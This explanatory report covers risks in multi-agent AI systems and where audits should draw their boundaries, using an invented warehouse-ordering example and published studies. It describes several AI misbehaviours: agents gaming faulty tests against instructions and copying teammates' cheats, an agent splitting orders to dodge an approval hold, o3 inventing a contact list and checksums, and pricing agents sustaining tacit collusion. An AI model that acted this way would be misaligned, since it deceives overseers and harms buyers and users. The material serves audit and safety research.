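# AI agents in larger systems: effects no single party controls, and where to draw the boundary of an audit

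## Agents, the systems around them, and what an audit examines

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it plan, act through tools such as databases and ordering systems, and observe the results, repeating these steps until the task ends. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents, and their agents increasingly interact with others inside and outside the company. These interactions can lead to outcomes that no single agent produced or that no single company could have prevented. The two main questions are how such outcomes arise and what an audit must include to detect them. An audit is a structured examination of a system against stated expectations, with evidence others can check.

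### An overfull warehouse

In an invented example, Firm A has a warehouse with room for 1,000 pallets. It holds 600, so 400 spaces are free. Firm A runs two agents on the same language model: a purchasing agent, which buys for expected sales, and a restocking agent, which tops up whatever runs low. Both read the same stock record, where a field labelled "available" gives the number of free spaces, 400. Each agent misreads this as the number of pallets in stock, calculates that the warehouse is 600 pallets short of full, and orders 600 from Firm B. Either order alone would bring the total to 1,200.

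Firm B's sales agent accepts both orders. Under Firm A's rules, a large order goes ahead unless a human approver places a hold on it within two hours. The approver should have held both orders but doesn't, and the warehouse overflows when the pallets arrive. The purchasing agent's software, having lost the first confirmation, also sends its order again, but the duplicate reaches Firm B too late to make any difference.

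The approver's lapse is ordinary. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, describes how people who receive repeated approval requests scrutinise them less and eventually approve them by reflex.

### The parts of an agent

Reid and colleagues describe a three-step loop in which an agent plans how to make progress, acts with the tools available, and observes what happened, then repeats. The restocking agent plans to check stock levels, queries the record, receives "400", plans an order, submits it, and receives Firm B's acceptance. Software that sends one prompt to a model and prints the answer has no such loop, and Reid and colleagues do not count it as an agent.

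Within the loop, the model plans, but it only produces output such as text. The harness is the software that turns this output into actions and turns the results back into input for the model. It can also contain checkpoints, such as Firm A's two-hour hold. Tools are what the agent can operate through the harness, in this case the stock record and the ordering system. Usage of these terms varies a little. Reid and colleagues call the software that adds tools and memory a "scaffold", while Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, count memory and tool definitions as part of the harness.

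Zhu and Cai write the whole arrangement as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the harness, E is the environment in which actions take effect, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority. U is usually called the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Firm A is the principal of the two buying agents, and Firm B is the principal of the sales agent. Firm A is also the deployer of its agents because it put them to use, while the company that built the model is the provider. Zhu and Cai deliberately exclude from U people who bear the consequences without having delegated anything, such as the lorry drivers queuing outside the full warehouse. They argue that these people need their own channels for notice, complaint and remedy.

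These distinctions matter because a test score measures the model and the system around it together. Zhu and Cai point to SWE-agent, a coding system whose designers gave a model commands and feedback suited to how it searches, edits and tests code. The interface affected performance even when the model stayed the same. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark that applies pressure to agents over many turns, likewise treats safety as a property of a model working through a particular harness in a particular environment. In the warehouse, the same model might have ordered correctly if one field had been relabelled "free spaces".

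### How agents come to affect one another

A multi-agent system is two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know, whether or not anyone designed them as a system. Firm A's purchasing agent and Firm B's sales agent are linked by the messages they exchange. The purchasing and restocking agents exchange no messages, but the stock record links them. If the purchasing agent had entered its order there, the restocking agent might have seen that more pallets were coming and ordered nothing. A shared market can also link agents. If Firm B's agent raises prices when orders surge, other buyers' agents may respond by buying early, and those buyers then affect one another through the price.

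The part of the example inside Firm A is closer to current practice than the part that crosses to Firm B. In consultations with a selection of firms in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that companies had several agents but seldom connected them by design. The agents interacted incidentally, through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Coding tools were an exception, because in them a lead agent already hands pieces of work to others. A separate summary by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, also titled *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), lists a procurement agent negotiating with a supplier's fulfilment agent among the potential uses.

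The technical connections are more developed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Twenty supported the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and six supported Agent2Agent, a standard for communication between agents.

Staufer and colleagues also found that nearly all 30 agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. They regard this as a potential single point of failure, through outages, price changes or a decline in a model's safety. Such dependence is one route to systemic risk, the risk of harm to a whole system such as a market or a public service. When one firm over-orders, the problem is local, but if hundreds of firms use the same model and the same ambiguous label, they may all over-order in the same week and leave the supplier with no stock for buyers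 who made no mistake.

### Emergent, untraceable, unstoppable

Accounts of such failures tend to treat three claims as one: that the outcome was emergent, that it is hard to trace, and that no one party could have stopped it. The claims are independent and require different remedies.

An emergent effect arises from the interaction between parts and is absent when each part is examined alone. The overflow at Firm A is not emergent, because either agent, tested alone with the same stock record, would overfill the warehouse. If each order were cut to 300 pallets, either one would fit into the 400 free spaces, but the two together would exceed them by 200. That overflow would be emergent, and a test of only whether one agent's order fits would miss it. It would still be easy to trace from two lines in the order log, and the approver could prevent it by holding one order.

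An error can be hard to trace even when the agents do not interact. Suppose both agents place orders through one shared account that does not record which agent used it, and one of them mistakenly places a single order for 600 pallets. The approver could have caught the mistake, but Firm A still cannot tell which agent to repair. Reid and colleagues list shared credentials as one way organisations lose the link between an agent's action and an accountable principal.

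A variant of the example with orders of 600 pallets illustrates the third claim. An outside logistics company now runs the restocking agent and buys from a different supplier, nobody approves the orders, and the warehouse must take whatever arrives. Once both orders are binding on their suppliers, each buyer can withdraw only its own, and the remaining order is enough to overfill the warehouse. No single party can then prevent the overflow. Yet it is not emergent, because either order alone would cause it, and it is not hard to trace, because both orders show who placed them. A day earlier, whoever maintained the stock record could have prevented the overflow by correcting the label. A claim that nobody could have stopped an outcome is therefore hard to assess until someone specifies the moment and the actions open to each party.

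In the original case, the approver could have stopped the overflow, but neither buying agent could. The purchasing and restocking agents are each a sufficient cause of the overflow, so the restocking agent still overfills the warehouse after an engineer repairs the purchasing agent. The engineer may mistake this for emergence.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a stricter, measurable criterion. Let X₁ and X₂ stand for what two agents do and Y for the outcome. The information that the agents' actions carry about the outcome then splits into four parts:

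I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either agent alone, while synergistic information is available only from both together. On this account, behaviour is emergent only if the synergistic part is above zero. This condition makes "emergent" precise enough for data to refute a claim of emergence, though it answers a slightly different question from the definition above.

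Suppose each of the two agents independently sends its order on half of all days. With orders of 600 pallets, the warehouse overflows if either agent orders; with orders of 300, it overflows only if both do. In both versions, the outcome carries 0.81 bits of uncertainty, and knowing one agent's action removes 0.31 bits of it. If redundancy is defined, as it commonly is, as the smaller of the two agents' individual contributions, both versions have 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.50 bits of synergy. The match doesn't depend on that definition, because swapping "sent" with "not sent" and "overflow" with "no overflow" turns one version into the other. If a shared model makes both agents order on exactly the same days, the synergy falls to zero in both versions, even the one where overflow takes two orders. The measure describes how actions and outcomes vary together, so it can't show whether one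 order would have been enough. That depends on what happens when the other order is removed.

The criterion seems better suited to claims about teamwork. Riedl and Rosas report an experiment in which agents in groups of ten each proposed a number, trying to make the sum match a hidden target. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low. The groups showed synergy significantly above zero, but synergy alone did not predict success. Performance improved when agents took complementary roles and also aligned on the goal, so a designer may want emergence in this sense.

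### What an audit is, and why it tends to stop at the model

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. It aims to provide assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. An evaluation is narrower. It measures or characterises a property, such as how often a model complies with a harmful request. An audit may contain many evaluations.

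Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor judges a whole system from only part of it and reaches a wrong conclusion. For example, safe components can be combined unsafely, as happened on a small scale with the two 300-pallet orders. Brundage and colleagues also found that, as of December 2025, third-party assessments concentrated on technical systems, and often on models alone. They propose much wider audits that also cover a developer's hardware and governance, but only for companies that develop leading models, not those that merely deploy them. An auditor could therefore follow the proposal at the model's provider and reach correct conclusions without examining Firm A.

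There are good reasons to start with the model. If most agents rely on three model families, studying a few models informs judgements about many products, as Staufer and colleagues acknowledge. Each model is also controlled by one company, which is seldom true of an agent. Their example is HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents. The platform cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect the underlying model. Perhaps as a result, only four of the 30 agents had a system card (a developer's published account of tests and risks) for the agent itself.

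The effort needed to examine a whole multi-agent system is another reason agents are examined one at a time. Reid and colleagues note that the possible states of a multi-agent system multiply with the number of agents, that identical starting points can lead to different results, and that agents and links may change during deployment. Even deciding where the system ends is difficult. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observed that AI systems were still "developed and tested in isolation". They attributed this partly to the rarity of multi-agent systems at the time and partly to the unsolved problems that even single agents present.

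Published tests follow the same pattern. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks that appeared between April 2023 and March 2026. Nine had multi-agent risk as a main focus. All nine ran in sandboxes with a restricted set of tools, and none tested failures cascading between agents in production. Tests of agents on their own have not produced a settled result either. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four benchmarks covering three kinds of risk and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models alike (a concordance of 0.10, where 1 means identical rankings).

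One of the nine, SafeAgents, suggests what isolated testing can miss. Li and colleagues report that, on one set of tasks, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% of the time against a group under a central coordinator. Such comparisons appear to be too rare. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security research on multi-agent systems, finds that evaluations often demonstrate a failure without isolating what interaction contributed. It recommends running a matched comparison with one principal where the attack has a single-principal counterpart. This distinguishes a failure the larger system inherited from one that interaction made worse. The same method works without an attacker. For example, Firm A's restocking agent, run alone, fails with the 600-pallet order and passes with the 300-pallet one.

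Isolated tests can also make an agent look worse than it is in use. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an imperfect agent can still add safety as a second check on a person, whose attention is known to lapse, if the two tend to make different mistakes. The restocking agent does little to protect Firm A from the purchasing agent's mistakes, because both run on the same model and misread the same field. A warehouse clerk who can see the shelves would be a better check, even if the clerk made more mistakes overall.

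## How errors and rule-breaking spread between agents

Firm A's two buying agents made the same mistake separately, because both read the same field. Errors can also pass from one agent to another through what the agents write. Suppose only the restocking agent misreads "available" and writes "stock down to 400 pallets" in a planning file that all the firm's agents use. The purchasing agent reads this note instead of the stock record and forecasts a shortage. A third agent, which prepares summaries for the human approver, sees that the note and the forecast agree and reports that two sources confirm the shortage. The approver has no way to see that the forecast came from the note.

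If two agents each misread a field one time in ten, independently, both are wrong one time in a hundred, so their agreement is added evidence that the reading is correct. If the second agent copies the first, both are wrong one time in ten, and their agreement adds no evidence beyond the first agent's reading. Anyone who doesn't know where each claim came from can't distinguish the two cases.

An agent can also treat another agent's output as permission. Suppose the purchasing agent splits one large order into ten small ones to avoid the approver's two-hour hold, and the order log marks all ten "accepted". The restocking agent may then split its own orders, even if its instructions forbid splitting.

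### How a claim gathers support

Later agents seem to correct few of the errors they receive. Reid and colleagues call these chains of errors "cascading reliability failures" and cite Barrak's measurements of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents fixed only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

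Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which an agent made a series of decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted "scouts". One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody had warned the agent that any scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so it could have caught the liar by comparing them. When that rate was higher, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%, while its stronger Mythos 5 model stayed near 85%.

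The other test rewarded trust in other agents. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four held favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were scattered among individual agents. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with only 17–36% for groups on the other models, although a single agent holding all the facts was nearly always right. More suspicion of other agents would help in the first test but hurt in this one. Firm A's agents therefore need some way to tell which claims deserve trust, and telling them to be more sceptical can't solve the firm's problem.

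### The contact list that never existed

The best-known case of an invented fact spreading among agents comes from the AI Village, a public experiment organised by AI Digest. Models from several companies pursue shared goals, each with its own computer, memory file and access to a group chat. In May and June 2025, four agents were organising a gathering in San Francisco to celebrate a story they had written. *Season 2 Recap*, AI Digest's original account, describes how OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet thought it was being told to create a file, and made an empty one with a name that matched the list.

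All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, while several people told them repeatedly that the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the project's helpdesk. The empty file was probably important because any agent that searched could now find a document with the right title, whereas before the list was only something o3 had mentioned.

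AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline of the project, adds that o3 reported checksums (fingerprints computed from a file's contents) for files that didn't exist. A model wrote the timeline, which comes with a warning that it may contain errors. The timeline also quotes a message from one of the organisers, which is better evidence. The organiser told the agents that the sign-ups they believed they had lost were not real, and guessed that one agent had hallucinated them and all the others had then recorded them in memory.

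Such errors persist because of how the agents keep their memories. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed the Village as an outside observer. After 40 actions, an agent must choose what to add to its memory file, and when the file grows too long, the agent summarizes it and works from the summary. This process tends to keep conclusions but lose the doubts and reasons behind them. In one incident, possibly the one already described, agents searched for a document they had hallucinated and interpreted the human correction as gaslighting. Their logs showed a long search, but this was not evidence that the document existed.

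Claims can also become exaggerated as they spread. Kozobarich describes a later project in which the agents offered charities a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection. The agents recorded this reply as evidence that the tool was useful, and by the end of the campaign they were telling other organisations that Heifer was using the tool to check more than 100 million people.

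Reid and colleagues recommend several relevant safeguards. One is provenance, a record of where each claim or document came from and whether anyone has verified it. An entry recording that the mailing list was based on a single chat message from o3 would have shown that Sonnet's file added no support. Another is to check important facts periodically against something outside the agents' own records. At Firm A, this could mean sending a clerk to count pallets before any order above a certain size. But provenance helps only if agents use it, and Kozobarich found that the Village agents wrote a great many records they never consulted again.

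A structured handoff helps catch missing information. The sending agent fills in a form with fixed fields instead of passing free text, and the receiving agent or a simple program checks that the form is complete. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a chatbot asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney without naming the departure airport. If the request is free text, the booking agent assumes the traveller is leaving from head office and buys the wrong ticket. With a form, it finds the airport field empty and asks before booking. But Firm A's stock record already had fixed fields, and both agents misread one of them. A form makes a missing value much easier to spot than a wrong or ambiguous one, so Firm A would also need to define what "available" means and check that the resulting order fits the free space.

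### Copied cheating

In the Village, agents passed on something they took to be true. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents also pass on reward hacking when their instructions forbid it. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, fixing the design and predictions of each in writing beforehand. They involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. About four-fifths ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

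Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited bypassing tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. A cheating agent made the test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that test's input.

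Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it failed. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in this record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work.

Imitation explains only part of the jump from 7% to 94%. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions stating that a submission counts as accepted once it passes the visible tests. With an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

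In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats each agent saw, which gives a better estimate of the example's own effect. Seeing one accepted cheat instead of none greatly increased cheating in all three models. The rate rose from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1, from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra, and from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, which was already prone to cheat without an example.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labeled "rejected", cheated themselves. Vaid offers two explanations for copying. Acceptance may work as permission, since agents were much more likely to copy a cheat labeled "accepted" and often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. The cheat also shows agents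 how to pass the faulty test. Every honest solution failed it, so agents could find working code only in a teammate's cheat, and that code still worked after the reviewer rejected it.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. This suggests that permission matters, but that most agents copied without it. Vaid proposes that systems label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the record altogether might help, but this is untested.

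Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came before the cheat was labelled "accepted". When the record had no labels, a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84. In another experiment, where agents could see one cheater, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the cheat had an "accepted" label, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. An honest agent's note in the record, explaining why it had stopped work, made almost no difference. At Firm A, a message explaining that "available" means free spaces would do the most good before the first mistaken order goes through.

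One model did not copy at all. With an accepted cheat in view, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

### Large networks, and what to test

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem over five rounds and could see the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. Every network had one planted agent that cheated in every round and 64 planted honest agents. On the first of two problems, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share cheating three rounds later was 12% instead of 30%.

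Imitation may not explain every cheat in these networks. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing code from six teammates who had followed the rule and failed. More importantly, all 3,055 agents on the second problem followed the rule, so the evidence for spread through large networks comes from a single programming problem. Each agent worked on only one problem, so this result does not show whether agents that cheated on the first would have kept cheating.

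Other experiments did test whether the habit lasted. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting fresh agents between tasks may be an easy safeguard, as long as the notes don't contain the error. The Village agents' memory files did contain it.

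These results are strong evidence against relying on tests of agents in isolation. With the same weights and the same rule against cheating, a model that seldom cheated alone did so nearly every time in a team. Testing for this effect need not be expensive. In several of the experiments, only one agent was running, and its "teammates" were just a planted file. A tester at Firm A could similarly give the restocking agent an order log that contains an accepted rule violation, and compare its behaviour with that of the same agent given a clean log.

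The size of the effect in ordinary work is much less certain. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Honest work on such a problem always looks like failure, which gives agents an unusually strong incentive to cheat.

### Why the rankings of models disagree

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models until they learned to cheat an automated grader, then showed the trained models' code to 14 other models. One trained model cheated by adding a configuration file that made failed tests appear as passes. After seeing ten of its submissions, Claude Opus 4.7 produced a confirmed cheat 84.9% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 76.5%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so only 0.4% of the time. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, the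 OpenAI models copied and the one Claude model refused.

The two studies tested different versions of Claude Opus, and copying rates vary by version. In the same test, Claude Opus 5 copied the configuration file only 17.4% of the time, compared with 84.9% for Opus 4.7. Rates also vary by type of cheat. Opus 4.7's rate was only 18.6% when the other trained model cheated by ending the test program early. Hu and colleagues suggest that the configuration file spread more easily because it resembles ordinary test code. They also note that a model may fail to copy a cheat because it is unable to reproduce it rather than unwilling. Vaid argues that this can't explain Opus 5.5's record, since that model identified the faulty test every time.

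When Hu and colleagues let models revise their code after a failed attempt, using the grader's error messages, GPT-5.5 cheated in 24.9% of the episodes that had begun with a failure. A company that chose GPT-5.5 for its 0.4% cheating rate would know little about how it behaves after a failed first attempt, which is common in coding. No single ranking seems safe to rely on outside the conditions that produced it.

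Hu and colleagues also derive a condition for when cheating grows as agents learn from one another's work. Let x be the share of cheats among passing submissions in one round. Each agent in the next round sees k of these submissions. Let θ₁ be the probability that the agent cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and u₀ the probability that it passes when none are. When cheats are rare, the chance of seeing one is about kx, so about kxθ₁ of new attempts are cheats, while about u₀ pass honestly. The share in the next round is therefore roughly

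x(next) ≈ R · x, where R = kθ₁ / u₀

Let R be the average number of new cheats that each cheat leads to in the next round. Cheating spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Suppose each agent sees five submissions and, if exactly one is a cheat, copies it 10% of the time. If agents can solve 80% of problems honestly, R is 0.625, and cheating falls from 2% to about 0.3% after four rounds. If they can solve only 40%, R is 1.25, and cheating grows from 2% to about 4.9%. Cheating spreads more easily on hard tasks because there are fewer honest submissions, so agents are more likely to see a cheat.

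The experiments fit this pattern. Across the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats as agents passed code along a chain. On hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro it could grow. Comments justifying the cheat also appeared in the code in those chains, and became more frequent and persuasive from one agent to the next. Vaid's problems are an extreme case because no honest program could pass, so all the accepted work was cheats. The 94% figure probably overstates how fast cheating would spread where honest work usually succeeds.

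Agents can pass on a cheat in prose as well as in code. When Hu and colleagues used the model that had learned the configuration trick as a planner, Llama 3.3 70B cheated on up to 40.9% of problems while following its plans. Plans from an untrained planner led to almost no cheating. Separate AI reviewers blocked most cheats before delivery, but most reviewers let more through when they could see that the code had passed the grader. The strictest reviewer also rejected some genuine solutions. A reviewer can keep a cheat out of the finished product, but Vaid's reviewer experiment showed that agents may copy the rejected code if they can still see it.

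Warnings appear much more effective in *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study of ideas that lead the agents adopting them to pass them on. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over people, and they spread both in small coding teams and along chains of agents that met briefly. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost immune to them, even when the researchers tried to develop messages that would overcome the warning. Vaid's warnings came from a teammate and were weak when the system had already accepted the cheat. A warning may work better when it comes from the operator before any exposure, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

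Papadopoulos and colleagues likewise found that susceptibility varied between models and that capability did not predict it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, while GPT-5.4 was roughly as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmful ideas spread less readily than benign ones, and many ideas changed in the retelling until little of the original was left. Ideas spread best when an agent saved them in a file that was part of its own standing instructions. The next attempt to pass them on then succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 17% when the agent saved them elsewhere. Preventing agents from rewriting those instructions would be a sensible precaution.

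### Spread among deployed agents

There is less evidence from real use. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and found several attempts to spread ideas of this kind but no sign of great success. When they built a local imitation of the site, their usual methods also failed. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the idea being spread.

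Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traced the spread of react-codeshift, a software package that had never existed. By January 2026, 237 GitHub repositories contained instructions telling agents to install it. The name had spread through skill files, which are reusable instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Developers or their agents had copied, adapted and even translated these files without checking that the package was real. According to Aikido, the security company where Eriksen works, the name first appeared in a batch of 47 skill files written by a model. The model had apparently blended the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod, and nobody had planted the false name.

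It isn't clear how much of the copying was done by agents, so this is only partly a case of spread between agents. Some agents did try to install the package, though, and anyone who registered its name could have supplied them with malicious code.

The case also shows the limits of checkpoints, which Reid and colleagues recommend for long tasks. A checkpoint is a saved state that an operator can return to after an error. Firm A could use one to erase a false stock note from its agents' memories, but that would not cancel an order Firm B had already accepted. Copies of the faulty react-codeshift instructions were spread across 237 repositories, and correcting the original file would not have corrected the others. Eriksen instead registered the package name and published an empty package under it, so that agents following the instructions would download nothing harmful.

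## How sound individual decisions add up to harm

Reasonable decisions by individual agents can combine to cause harm, even when no agent passes a false claim or a cheat to another. For example, two buying agents might each order 300 pallets when they share only 400 free spaces. On a larger scale, such decisions can affect a whole market, including people who don't use agents.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

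Hammond and colleagues sort such failures by the agents' goals and by whether cooperation is desirable. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Firm A's two buying agents are an example, since both serve the same firm. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and the result could have been better for at least one of them and no worse for the others. Two firms' agents are in conflict when each hoards a scarce product because the other might. Collusion is cooperation between agents that ought to compete, such as two suppliers' sales agents keeping prices high together.

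Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with two driving models. They trained one to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the US, and the other by moving left, as in India. Either rule works well when every driver follows it, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

One example of conflict is GovSim, a 2024 test in which groups of agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Those models are now old, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones. But agents in these situations still have the same incentive to take more, because each keeps all of its own gain and shares the loss with the others.

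Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures. Information asymmetries mean some agents know things others don't. Network effects let a small change in the agents or their connections alter the whole group's behaviour. Selection pressures, from training or from customers' choices, can favour agents with undesirable habits. Destabilising dynamics arise when agents keep adapting to one another. Commitment and trust problems prevent deals that would benefit everyone. Emergent agency means a group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has. Multi-agent security covers the new vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit when agents are connected. The categories overlap, and the list isn't meant to be complete.

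### How prices stay high without an agreement

In tacit collusion, competitors keep prices high without communicating. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes how pricing agents could begin to do this. Each seller's agent aims to maximise profit and monitors competitors' prices. One agent raises its price slightly. Another detects the increase and follows it, because it can keep its customers and earn more on each sale. Since the increase has held, the first agent keeps the higher price or tries another increase, even though no manager at either firm has agreed to anything.

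Sellers have difficulty keeping prices high because each could gain by undercutting the others. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) measured how language models respond to this incentive in a simulated market. Four firms sold similar products that cost 1.00 to make. If each firm chose its best price given the others' prices, all four would charge 1.33 and earn 0.08 per round. A single owner of all four would charge 2.05, and each firm would earn 0.20. But a firm that dropped its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would earn 0.34 and reduce the others' earnings to 0.08 each.

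A language model set each firm's price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they mentioned neither coordination nor undercutting. It saw all four prices from the last 20 rounds along with its own sales and profits, and it could not send messages. Lee used the cheapest models from four providers (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash) with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. There were eleven combinations of models, each with 20 runs of 200 rounds. Lee scored each run by the share of the possible extra profit that the firms captured:

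collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0% at the competitive profit and 100% at the monopoly profit. These are the results for eight of the combinations, over the last 50 rounds:

| Models setting the four prices | Collusion index | Average price | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
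| Gemini only | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT only | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

GPT's score is negative because its firms' prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying. The sellers earned less on average than they would have by competing.

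Prices in these markets mostly fell to their final level, whereas Darius and colleagues describe prices that rose. Every Gemini firm opened at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for up to about 30 rounds and stopped. After that, a Gemini firm that was newly undercut by a competitor lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and a Claude firm did so 18% of the time. These firms seldom retaliated, although economists usually explain tacit collusion by the threat of retaliation. Four of the Gemini-only runs stayed at the opening price of 3.00, which gave each firm less than half the competitive profit. Some of the high prices therefore look more like inertia than strategy, though buyers pay the same amount in either case.

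An earlier experiment by Fish and colleagues gives better evidence of strategy. In it, GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that the agents reached high prices without any instruction to collude. Fish and colleagues then inserted worries about price wars into the agents' reasoning and reran the market from that point. Prices rose significantly, which suggests that such reasoning helps keep them high.

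Using different models doesn't reliably prevent the problem. The index averaged 31% in Lee's mixed markets and 40% in single-model markets, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some mixtures seemed to raise collusion and others to lower it, but none of these effects remained significant after Lee corrected for testing seven mixtures. The results showed more clearly that Gemini held prices up in mixed markets, while Claude and DeepSeek earned more by charging slightly less. An investigator who looked only for the most profitable seller could miss the one keeping prices high.

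The evidence is also mixed on whether simply telling agents not to collude solves the problem. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), this instruction brought prices down to about 1.03 to 1.05, close to the cost of production. However, Lee describes a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did. The agents in that study chose quantities instead of prices, which may explain the difference. A firm would need to test the instruction in its own market before relying on it.

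The software around the model also matters. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied firms selling identical products, where the cheapest seller takes every customer and competition should push prices down to cost. Agents kept prices high when they set a price every round after reading the raw figures from recent rounds, including rivals' prices. Prices moved towards the competitive level when agents received only a summary of their past results and chose a range of prices for the next 25 rounds. The two setups differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was decisive, but it supports the paper's conclusion that an audit of pricing agents must examine how firms deploy them, as well as the prompt and the model.

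The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from older pricing software at German petrol stations. Hammond and colleagues report that profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors after stations adopted it. According to Lee, margins rose only where both competitors had adopted the software. A test of one station's software against a competitor without it would therefore not have shown the effect. If Firm B and its competitors used pricing agents that behaved this way, Firm A would pay more for every pallet, and nothing in its own records would look wrong.

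### When each reaction becomes the next input

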